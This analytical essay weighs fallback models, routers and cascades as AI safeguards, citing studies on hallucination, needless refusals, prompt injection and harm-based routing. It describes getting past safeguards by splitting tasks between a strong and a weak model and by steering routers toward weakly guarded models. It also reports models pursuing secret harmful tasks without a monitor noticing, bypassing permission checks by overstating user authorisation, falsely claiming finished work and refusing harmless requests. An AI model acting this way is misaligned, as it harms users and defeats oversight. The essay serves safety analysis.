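An attacker who also has access to the primary model may be able to do more than the fallback model could do alone. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined a strong, well-guarded model with a weak, compliant one to carry out harmful tasks, such as writing insecure code and manipulative social media posts. Sometimes a person split the task into parts. In other cases, the weak model wrote harmless-looking questions for the strong one and used the answers to finish the task. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on their age, because the strong model's harmless answers supply the ability that the weak one lacks.

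Combining two models should work best when the difficult part of a task looks innocent. In hacking, Opus 4.8 is weakest at turning a crash into control of a program. That step is difficult to disguise, and Fable 5's classifiers specifically target it, so the method is probably less useful there than it was in the 2024 experiments. It may be more useful in biology, where Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

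Tests of Fable 5's safeguards give some idea of what partial answers an attacker could get from it. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get a complete long attack. An attacker might be able to use a more compliant model to connect partial answers like these.

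The low number of successful attacks in the contest with Gray Swan is weak evidence about the risk from combining models. The rules let people use other AI models, but an attack counted only if the tested model did all the key intellectual work, so an attack in which two models shared the hard parts would not have counted.

### A gap that moves

The fallback model also gets stronger over time. If it trails the primary model by six months, it will cross any fixed danger threshold about six months after the primary does. Fallback then only delays access to a dangerous ability, unless the developer keeps that ability out of the fallback model or stops upgrading the model.

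The delay helps less when progress is fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, a fallback model that trails the primary model by six months can handle tasks about 41 percent as long. A year later, the next fallback model will handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the original primary could.

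A model reaches "Critical", the highest danger level OpenAI defines for cybersecurity, if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models one level lower, at "High". AISI's Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Falling back from Astra to Sol would therefore mean using a model below the Critical level. But if OpenAI's next primary model fell back to Astra, the fallback itself would be at the Critical level.

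Anthropic's fallback models have also gotten better at hacking. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 produced full exploits 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is stronger still, though Anthropic found that it remains behind Mythos 5, mainly at writing exploits.

A weaker model can catch up in general ability faster than in dangerous skills. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 is about as good as Fable 5 at many practical tasks but weaker in offensive hacking and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided training it on relevant material. Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests Anthropic reports. Choosing a fallback model for its weaker dangerous skills is more promising than choosing one for its age or size, because it gives attackers less help while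 still giving honest users a model that is good at most things.

The models attackers can get elsewhere are also improving. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Attackers can run these open-weight models on their own machines and easily remove the safeguards. If the lag stays that short, a fallback model older than about seven months may offer little that attackers can't already get. But AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. If they don't, a fallback model with skills comparable to those two could give attackers substantial help for longer.

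## Errors that reach honest users: false statements, needless refusals and bad actions

Most people whose requests go to a fallback model want nothing harmful. For them, the risk depends on how often the weaker model gets things wrong, which is the honest-user term in the formula for expected harm. Smaller models know less, but they don't always make more false statements, because they can decline to answer. The evidence against small, old models is stronger when they work as agents, using software to carry out tasks, than when they only answer questions.

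### How to count false statements

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline. Accuracy alone can't separate the last two, although a false answer is usually worse for the user than "I don't know". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that does separate them. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test asks 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, with no access to tools, and the instructions tell each model that declining is better than being wrong. Another AI model then grades the answers as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The three main measures are

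accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − correct)

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. A model with a high rate may therefore still give few false answers if its accuracy is high. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy). The table gives this share for four models from the test's launch in November 2025. The Opus 4.1 figures were calculated from its accuracy and its index of 4.8.

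| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

On these questions, falling back from Opus 4.1 to the small Haiku 4.5 would have produced about 9 fewer false answers per 100 questions, but also 20 fewer correct ones. If a false answer does k times as much damage as a correct answer does good, the net value per 100 questions is 36 − 31k for Opus 4.1 and 16 − 22k for Haiku 4.5, so Haiku 4.5 is better once k exceeds about 2. The value of k is probably higher than that for questions about drug doses, but seems lower for a pub quiz.

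### A smaller model and an older one

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) shows why size and age need separate treatment. It uses PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people, to compare o3 with o4-mini, a smaller model released at the same time, and with the older o1.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini (smaller) | 36% | 48% | 16% |
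| o1 (older) | 47% | 16% | 37% |

The last column is based on the assumption that both of OpenAI's rates are shares of all questions. This assumption fits OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a larger set of short factual questions.

Falling back from o3 to o4-mini would have given users fewer correct answers and more false ones, so accuracy could not justify it at any value of k. Falling back to o1 would have halved the false answers but given users 12 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. The models' hallucination rates ranked in the same order on SimpleQA, at 79 percent for o4-mini, 51 percent for o3 and 44 percent for o1, but o1's advantage over o3 was smaller.

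OpenAI expected this result for o4-mini because smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. The newer o3 made more claims overall, both correct and false, but OpenAI wrote that fully explaining its result would take more research.

### Why a small model can be careful

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why models guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer, so developers who train models to do well on such tests end up rewarding guesses.

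Penalizing wrong answers changes when a model should guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points, and declining earns nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With the AA-Omniscience penalty of one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of nine points the threshold is 90 percent.

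Kalai and colleagues also prove that the first stage of training produces some errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only that stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. Later training can still teach it to decline to answer.

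A small model can learn this too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, compares o4-mini with a newer small model on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Per 100 questions, the newer small model gave 2 fewer correct answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer false ones. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first. The newer model also made fewer errors than the larger o3 and o1 on the same test, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

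A model with little knowledge can find it easier to recognize its limits. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, where a model with no grasp of the language can say so, while one with some Māori has to judge how far to trust its own answer. This weakens the assumption that a less capable fallback model must mislead people more. But the model still has to learn to decline questions it can't answer, which o4-mini evidently had not done.

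### Size and age in 2026

More recent testing by Artificial Analysis still found a strong correlation between model size and accuracy but none between size and hallucination rate, according to The Decoder. In a September 2026 snapshot of the test results, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models listed, at 1 percent. It almost certainly achieved this by declining to answer nearly every question it didn't know, which would make it a harmless but not very useful fallback for factual questions.

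Comparisons within model families show some effect of size. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tested two sizes of model from each of five families with downloadable weights, and measured how often the models answered when they should have declined.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3B: 33.7% | 8B: 22.4% |
| Qwen | 4B: 38.0% | 9B: 12.7% |
| Phi-4 | mini: 35.1% | 14B: 19.5% |
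| Gemma | 4B: 43.3% | 12B: 27.9% |
| Ministral | 3B: 25.2% | 14B: 38.0% |

The larger model did better in four families and worse in the fifth. The tendency also seems fairly easy to change. A moderate adjustment to the models' internal processing lowered Phi-4 mini's rate to 14.4 percent, below that of the unadjusted 14B model.

The large gap in the Qwen family may depend on the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 had hallucination rates of 80 and 82 percent on AA-Omniscience, and both gave wrong answers to about 70 percent of all questions. Age also made little difference. The previous 4B model had a rate of 84 percent, although the new one scored 9 points higher on the company's index of general ability. A business that chose its fallback model by overall score would have learned almost nothing about how often that model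 makes false statements.

The best large models now answer many more factual questions correctly than those of 2025, but they differ widely in how readily they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, gives Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and an index of 46, which means it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which works out at about 59 percent correct and 5 percent wrong. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's fallback switched on, so some of its answers may have come from a weaker model.

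A company's models do not improve steadily on this measure. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 declines to answer less often than its predecessor did and gives both more correct and more wrong answers, for about the same net score. Opus 5, one of the models Fable 5 falls back to, also tends to answer when unsure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives its hallucination rate as 50 percent. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than Sonnet 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 had improved markedly on hallucination compared with Sonnet 4.6.

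Declining helps less when the question contains a mistake. If a user asks why a drug cures a disease that it doesn't cure, a good answer has to correct the premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview handled 80.0 percent of false premises honestly, compared with 76.0 percent for Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5, the oldest and smallest of the three, did much worse than the others even though it had been unusually careful on direct factual questions. For a patient with a mistaken belief, the result on false premises may be more relevant than the one on direct questions.

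### Needless refusals

There is little evidence that weaker models refuse more harmless requests, and the differences between models are mostly small. In OpenAI's April 2025 tests, o4-mini wrongly refused 19 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 16 percent for o3 and 14 percent for o1. OpenAI picked these requests because they resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals.

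Among the Claude models of late 2025, the most capable refused harmless requests most often. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives refusal rates on these requests of 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5, 0.13 percent for the older Opus 4.1 and 0.05 percent for the smaller Sonnet 4.5. Falling back from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 would have prevented about 18 refusals per 10,000 harmless requests. Anthropic later reported very low rates for Fable 5 and Opus 5, so there is no sign that its strongest models keep refusing more often.

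The differences are larger in security work, and a model's age matters more there. Anthropic gave its models 61 harmful and 61 permitted cybersecurity coding requests, and ran each one ten times. The small Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, helped with 98.9 percent of the permitted requests and refused 84.3 percent of the harmful ones. The older Haiku 4.5 helped with 88.7 percent of the permitted requests and refused 66.6 percent of the harmful ones. It therefore refused about ten times as many permitted requests as Haiku 5.5 and complied with about twice as many harmful ones.

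Haiku 5.5 also refused the harmful requests slightly more often than the much stronger Opus 5.5, at 84.3 percent compared with 81.0 percent. With only 61 requests in each group, this difference could easily be chance. A newer model does not necessarily improve on both kinds of error. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

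These figures cover only the models' own refusals and leave out requests blocked by separate classifiers, such as Fable 5's.

### Agents that obey the wrong instructions

An agent reads emails, web pages and files while it works. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, such as telling the agent to forward the user's private messages. This puts honest users at risk, and using a weaker model doesn't reduce the damage much, because even a weak model can forward an email.

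In the newest results, a model's age had a very large effect on how often attacks succeeded, and its size had a smaller one. Anthropic tested three models on a benchmark from Gray Swan, AISI and a US government testing centre, without the extra protections it adds in its products. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 83.2 percent of cases against Haiku 4.5, 7.1 percent against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 percent against Opus 5.5.

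So a company that fell back from Opus 5.5 to the current small model would expose its users to seven times the risk, or 83 times if it fell back to the previous small model instead. The average for Haiku 5.5 also covers big differences between tasks. Attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time when it wrote code, 4.0 percent when it used tools, and 24.4 percent when it operated a computer through its screen. It could therefore be a reasonable fallback for a coding assistant but a poor one for an agent that fills in web forms.

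In a second test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in a thousand worked against Haiku 5.5, about the same as against Anthropic's most advanced models. Against Haiku 4.5, 58 percent worked on coding tasks and 19 percent on computer use. The comparison may be unfair to Haiku 4.5, because the attacker may have been trained against it. But real attackers have also had longer to practise on older models, so the disadvantage is not only a result of how the test was run.

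### Agents that make their own mistakes

Smaller models also tend to be worse at following instructions when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI noted this general pattern in 2025, when o4-mini did slightly worse than o3 at deciding which instruction should take priority.

The best comparison for 2026 comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions in which Anthropic looked for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying, flattery and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sonnet 5.5 did better than the older Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight, and the larger Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most. Anthropic also found the model behind Fable 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs it had not received or falsely claim to have completed a task. Anthropic was testing its own models, and an AI model graded the sessions, but the direction of the results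 is consistent.

Weaker agents also go wrong sooner on long tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. In 2025 its estimates were about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 minutes for o4-mini, a modest gap. Anthropic reports that both Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had trouble with longer, open-ended research in 2026. Switching models partway through a task probably makes failure more likely, since the fallback model has to continue another model's plan.

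Stronger models can do more damage when they misbehave, though, so falling back may help. Anthropic gave its models an ordinary job along with a secret harmful one, such as creating a hidden way into a computer system, and tested whether they could do the harmful one without an automated monitor catching them. On one test, when the monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 percent. Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

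Anthropic also found such problems in real use when it monitored its own staff's use of the model behind Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs monitored, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It did so while trying to finish the user's task. An error that rare matters less to most users than a 7 percent chance that a model will obey an attacker's hidden instructions, although the two figures come from very different settings and a single bad case could still be serious.

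### Sending difficult conversations to a stronger model

OpenAI has used switching in the opposite direction. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The main example was a user showing signs of acute distress.

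OpenAI's two reasons were that reasoning models spend longer considering the context and that it trains them to reason about its safety rules while answering. In its tests, such models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Both reasons concern the quality of the answer to someone who may be in danger, and nobody in this situation gains from a less capable model.

By the end of the month the system was in testing. Users reacted strongly, including some who had chosen the older GPT-4o and were getting answers from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He said that the system worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that he described a broader trigger than the original announcement did, one that covered sensitive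 and emotional topics in general.

OpenAI's published measurements concern a different change, made a few weeks later. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the share of answers that stayed within OpenAI's policies before and after the update.

| Test | August version | October version |
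|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Users expressing an intent to harm themselves | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August figures greatly overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. AI models also did the grading. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss, and it came from retraining the fast model rather than switching to another one.

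After the update, OpenAI said that GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*. The site also reported that ChatGPT would then move distressed users from the reasoning model to Instant. If so, the switch reversed direction within about a month, because training had closed the gap between the models that had justified the original switch. However, the share of false answers on SimpleQA rose slightly with the update, from 49 to 52 percent.

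A newer, more capable model may not be the right choice for these users either. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and it had to address most of them through the standing instructions in its app. As with jailbreaks, a company has to test the specific model on the kind of conversation in question.

OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's fallback for biology are compatible in principle. A service has reason to use a less capable model when the worst outcome is expert help for an attacker, and a more capable one when the worst outcome is a bad answer to a vulnerable person. But one request can raise both concerns. For example, someone who asks about the symptoms of poisoning may be planning a crime or may have just swallowed something.

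### Extra errors per million sessions

How much harm fallback does to honest users depends mainly on how many people a service diverts to the fallback model. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions and diverts 5 percent of them, and the rate of damaging errors in those sessions is 4 percentage points higher than it would have been with the primary model. Then 50,000 sessions fall back, and about 2,000 of them go wrong because of the switch.

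To weigh these errors against misuse, suppose that 1 percent of the diverted sessions are harmful, which leaves 49,500 honest sessions and 1,980 extra errors. At the compliance rates used earlier, the primary model would have helped in 10 of the 500 harmful sessions, and the fallback model helps in 30. Count each successful misuse of the primary model as one unit of harm. If each misuse of the fallback does a quarter as much harm, switching lowers the harm from misuse from 10 units to 7.5. The switch then reduces total harm only if the average extra error does less than 1/790 of a unit. If each misuse of the fallback does half as much harm, the harm from misuse rises to 15 units, and the switch increases both misuse harm and errors.

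Switching is easier to justify if the fallback model can't do the most harmful tasks. In the earlier example where those tasks were 20 times as harmful as the rest, the switch would prevent 26 units of harm across the 500 harmful sessions, and each extra error could do up to 1/76 of a unit of harm before the errors outweighed that benefit. A few thousand mistaken answers about homework would do little harm by comparison, but the same number about medication might do a lot.

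The four-point difference is an assumption, and the real one could be much larger or even negative. On the medical image questions described earlier, the older Opus models scored at least 18 percentage points lower than Fable 5. A gap that size would mean about 8,900 fewer correct answers among the honest sessions. With the AA-Omniscience figures for Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, however, the switch would remove about 4,500 false answers, along with 9,900 correct ones.

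Refusing every flagged request would avoid the fallback model's errors, but 49,500 honest people would get no answer. If the fallback model makes an error in 10 percent of sessions, 4,950 of those people get a faulty answer and the other 44,550 get a sound one.

A more precise classifier does better than either option. If it diverted 85 percent fewer honest sessions and still caught every harmful one, the extra errors would fall from 1,980 to about 300. A rollback moves everyone, so the same four-point difference would produce about 40,000 extra errors. If one session in a thousand across the whole service were harmful, the rollback would prevent only 5 units of misuse. It would be worthwhile only if the average error did less than about 1/8,000 of a unit of harm.

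## Experiments on routers and cascades

Some services save money by using a router or a cascade to decide which requests a weaker model answers. In experiments, cost-saving routers often sent harmful requests to the model with weaker safeguards. Routers designed to reduce harm worked on familiar kinds of requests but did little better than a single carefully chosen model on unfamiliar ones.

### How a router picks a model

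A router estimates how well each model would answer a request before any of them has answered it, and weighs that against the cost. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove that for a given budget the best rule is to pick the model with the highest value of

q − λ × c

where q is the estimated quality of the model's answer, c is its estimated cost, and λ is how much quality the service will give up to save one unit of cost. A smaller budget requires a larger λ.

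Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, an answer costs 1 cent from the small model and 5 cents from the large one, and λ is 0.05. For a request to tidy up an email, the router might estimate a quality of 0.90 for the small model and 0.95 for the large one. The scores are then 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so the small model answers. For a difficult proof, the router might estimate 0.30 and 0.80. The scores are then 0.25 and 0.55, so the large model answers.

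With only two models, the rule is often a single threshold. RouteLLM, a set of routers that Isaac Ong and colleagues published in 2024, estimates the probability that the stronger model would give the better answer. If that probability is at least α, the stronger model answers; otherwise, the weaker one does. Raising α saves money by sending more requests to the weaker model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) reports that RouteLLM was trained on about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples.

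### How a cascade decides to escalate

After the cheap model in a cascade answers, a scoring step estimates the answer's quality, for example from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the service sends the question to the next model.

Cascades for language models are older than RouteLLM. *RouteNLP* (2026) credits Varshney and Baral with savings of up to 88.9 percent in 2022. The best-known early system is FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in 2023. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) explains that FrugalGPT learns one fixed list of models, tries them in that order for every request, and stops when a scoring function accepts an answer.

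Suppose 1,000 requests arrive at the prices above. The small model gets 200 of them wrong, and the large model would get 50 wrong. The scoring step gives a low score to 150 of the small model's wrong answers and 80 of its correct ones, so 230 requests go to the large model, which gets 30 of them wrong.

| Who answers | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $10.00 | 200 |
| Cascade | $21.50 | 80 |
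| Large model only | $50.00 | 50 |

The cascade costs less than half as much as the large model and avoids most of the small model's errors. Of the 80 errors that remain, 50 are answers from the small model that scored well, so the cascade never sent those questions to the large model.

A cascade depends on accurate estimates of the quality of an answer, and a router on accurate estimates of how well each model will handle a request. Dekoninck and colleagues combined the two into "cascade routing", which can start with any model and then stop or try another. They tested it on SWE-Bench, a set of software problems, and let the system check each answer against the real tests. Cascade routing scored 54.1, compared with 40.5 for routing alone (the score averages quality over a range of budgets). On ordinary question sets, where the system had only rough estimates of quality, it gained at most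 1.2 points over the other methods. Poor estimates also hurt routing alone. In one experiment with five models, adding a lot of random error to the estimates cut its score from 81.2 to 71.3, barely above the 69.2 for a fixed mix of models that ignored the content of the requests.

These experiments measured quality and cost, and a cascade that does well on both may still be unsafe. If the cheap model complies fluently with a harmful request, the scoring step may accept the answer and stop. If the cheap model refuses, a scoring step that rates refusals as poor answers will pass the request to the next model, so the attacker gets to try both models without rewording anything.

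### Harmful requests that look easy

Neither the router's rule nor the cascade's includes harm as a factor. A scam email is short and easy to write, so a router based only on quality and cost will tend to send the request to the small model.

Kassem and colleagues tested where routers send 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and several sets of ordinary tasks, many of them deliberately simple. Three routers came from RouteLLM and, in the safety tests, chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023. Two commercial routers came from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. One chose between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the share of requests each router sent to the stronger model.

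| Router | Writing | Simple code | Simple maths | Translation | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 45% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 8B classifier | 55% | 92% | 100% | 98% | 48% |
| Random choice | 55% | 57% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Amazon, Llama models | 75% | 32% | 70% | 65% | 69% |
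| Amazon, Claude models | 70% | 30% | 64% | 80% | 10% |

The first two routers used GPT-4o for arithmetic that a weak model could do and sent almost every harmful request to Mistral-7B. They evidently routed requests more by topic than by difficulty. Adding a few words associated with another topic changed the routing decision 98 percent of the time.

Mistral-7B complied with all the harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, while GPT-4o refused all those without one. With the matrix factorization router, the service would therefore have complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that didn't use a jailbreak. Choosing between the two models at random would have reduced that to about 50 percent. Because GPT-4o refused all of these requests, sending them to Mistral-7B could only add harm, however poor its answers were.

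This is close to a worst case, because Mistral-7B had hardly any resistance. If the weaker model had refused as reliably as GPT-4o, the same routing would have done no damage. The 10 percent figure for Amazon's Claude router may therefore be less alarming than it looks. Kassem and colleagues report where that router sent the requests but not how the models answered, and Claude 3 Haiku may have refused most of them. Even GPT-4o was vulnerable to a persuasion attack, which succeeded 60 percent of the time.

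The training data is probably the cause, but the evidence is thin. For 45 of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, Kassem and colleagues found very similar examples in RouteLLM's training data. People who compare an answer with a refusal may vote for the answer, which would teach the router that a more compliant model does better on harmful requests. But the paper also describes the training examples that resemble AdvBench as mostly favouring the strong model, which would teach the router the opposite. Lowering α would send more harmful requests to GPT-4o, but also more ordinary ones, which would give up much of the saving.

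### How far outsiders can steer a router

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could change a router's choice of model by adding text to a request. They used four RouteLLM routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B, and set α so that half the requests went to each model. Their harmful prompts were 50 questions, each asked plainly and in four jailbreak versions. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 10.4 percent of these prompts and Mixtral to 76 percent.

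| Router | Harmful answers, no steering | Harmful answers, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B classifier | 40.4% | 50.8% |

Sending half the prompts to each model at random would produce harmful answers about 43 percent of the time. Without steering, then, these routers were about as good as chance at keeping harmful prompts away from Mixtral. Routing raised the share of harmful answers by 30 to 35 percentage points compared with GPT-4o alone, more than the further 7 to 31 points added by steering.

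Steering worked best against the matrix factorization router, where it redirected 92 percent of the prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o. Against the other routers it never redirected more than 45 percent, and some attempts on the Llama classifier pushed harmful prompts towards GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the added text, which tends to make a request look more complex. For the same reason, outsiders could much more easily push ordinary requests up to the expensive model, which wastes money but does not weaken the safeguards.

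The proposed defence is a small classifier that compares each new request with a few known ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest tampering. It separated tampered requests from ordinary ones with more than 99 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5 percent of ordinary requests on average. With complex but legitimate requests, the error rate was about 4 percent. When attackers knew the router's internal workings and adapted to the defence, 26 to 32 percent of attempts still succeeded. Letting the four routers vote on each request gave almost no protection, because an attack that worked on one usually worked on the others.

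Most of these tests steered simple, harmless questions to GPT-4o, so it is less certain how well the defence works when harmful requests are steered to a weaker model. Even a perfect defence against steering would have left the share of harmful answers at 40 to 45 percent in this set-up. To lower that share further, a service would have to change what the router optimises or improve the weaker model's refusals.

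### Choosing the comparison with hindsight

Bhatti and Vaddina built routers that choose models by predicted harm instead of quality, using published results for 44 models on HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. Each router predicts from the wording of a request how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, then sends the request to the model with the lowest predicted risk.

Such a router has to do better than the simplest alternative, which is to send every request to one safe model. The result depends on how the evaluator picks that model. One option is to pick whichever model gave the fewest harmful answers on the test itself, but this uses results that neither the router nor a company choosing a model in advance would have. It is fairer to pick the model using one set of requests and test it on another.

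Bhatti and Vaddina made both comparisons on categories of harmful request that neither the router nor the fairly chosen model had seen. The table gives the average number of harmful answers per 100 requests.

| Models to choose from | Single model, picked with hindsight | Single model, picked in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 13.9 |
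| All 44 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

In every row, the router gives more harmful answers than the model chosen in hindsight, but 0.7 to 3.1 fewer per 100 than the model picked in advance. Very little of that gain came from matching requests to models. The researchers tuned how much each individual request affected the routing, and the best setting was nearly always zero, which sent every request to the same model. With two models to choose from, 98 percent of the average gain came from a slightly better choice of that single model, and the median gain was zero.

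The router's predictions were much worse for categories of request it hadn't trained on. When comparing a request that a model answered harmfully with one it answered safely, the router rated the first as riskier 86 percent of the time for familiar categories and 65 percent of the time for new ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. A router that acted fully on its predictions would have needed to rank such pairs correctly about 79 percent of the time with two models, or 68 percent with all 44, to match the single model picked in advance.

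On familiar categories, the router gave 1.5 to 3.6 fewer harmful answers per 100 than even the hindsight choice. A safety router can therefore be worthwhile for a service whose harmful traffic changes little. That stability is hard to count on, because attackers who keep failing have a reason to try something new.

Departing from the single model also added the most harmful answers on the most dangerous requests. Bhatti and Vaddina sorted requests into four bands by how many models answered them harmfully. When the router chose a different model from the one picked in advance, it added fewer than 1 harmful answer per 100 in the lowest band and 33 per 100 in the highest. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because the router has more ways to choose badly when most models handle a request badly, but the pattern remained after an adjustment for this.

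The hindsight effect was large on only this one of the study's seven safety datasets, and its size depended on the grader. With all 44 models, the gap between the hindsight choice and the advance choice was 11.3 harmful answers per 100 when either of two AI judges could label an answer harmful, and 1.2 when the GPT-based judge decided alone.

These results favour using one well-tested fallback model over a system that tries to predict the safest model for each request. But a company can't choose that model on harm alone, because the safest of the 44 models refused harmless requests at well above the median rate.

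### When the fallback model decides the outcome

Routers are also at a disadvantage with agents, because they pick a model before the agent opens the web page or file that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that on AgentDojo, a test of such attacks, a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points compared with a single model picked in advance. One reason is that the safest model on the test was already nearly immune to the attacks, so there was little harm left to prevent.

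A service could instead switch models during a task. The researchers simulated a system that checks whether the first model openly recognises an attack. If so, that model keeps the task, since it is already declining the hidden instructions. Otherwise, a fallback model takes over.

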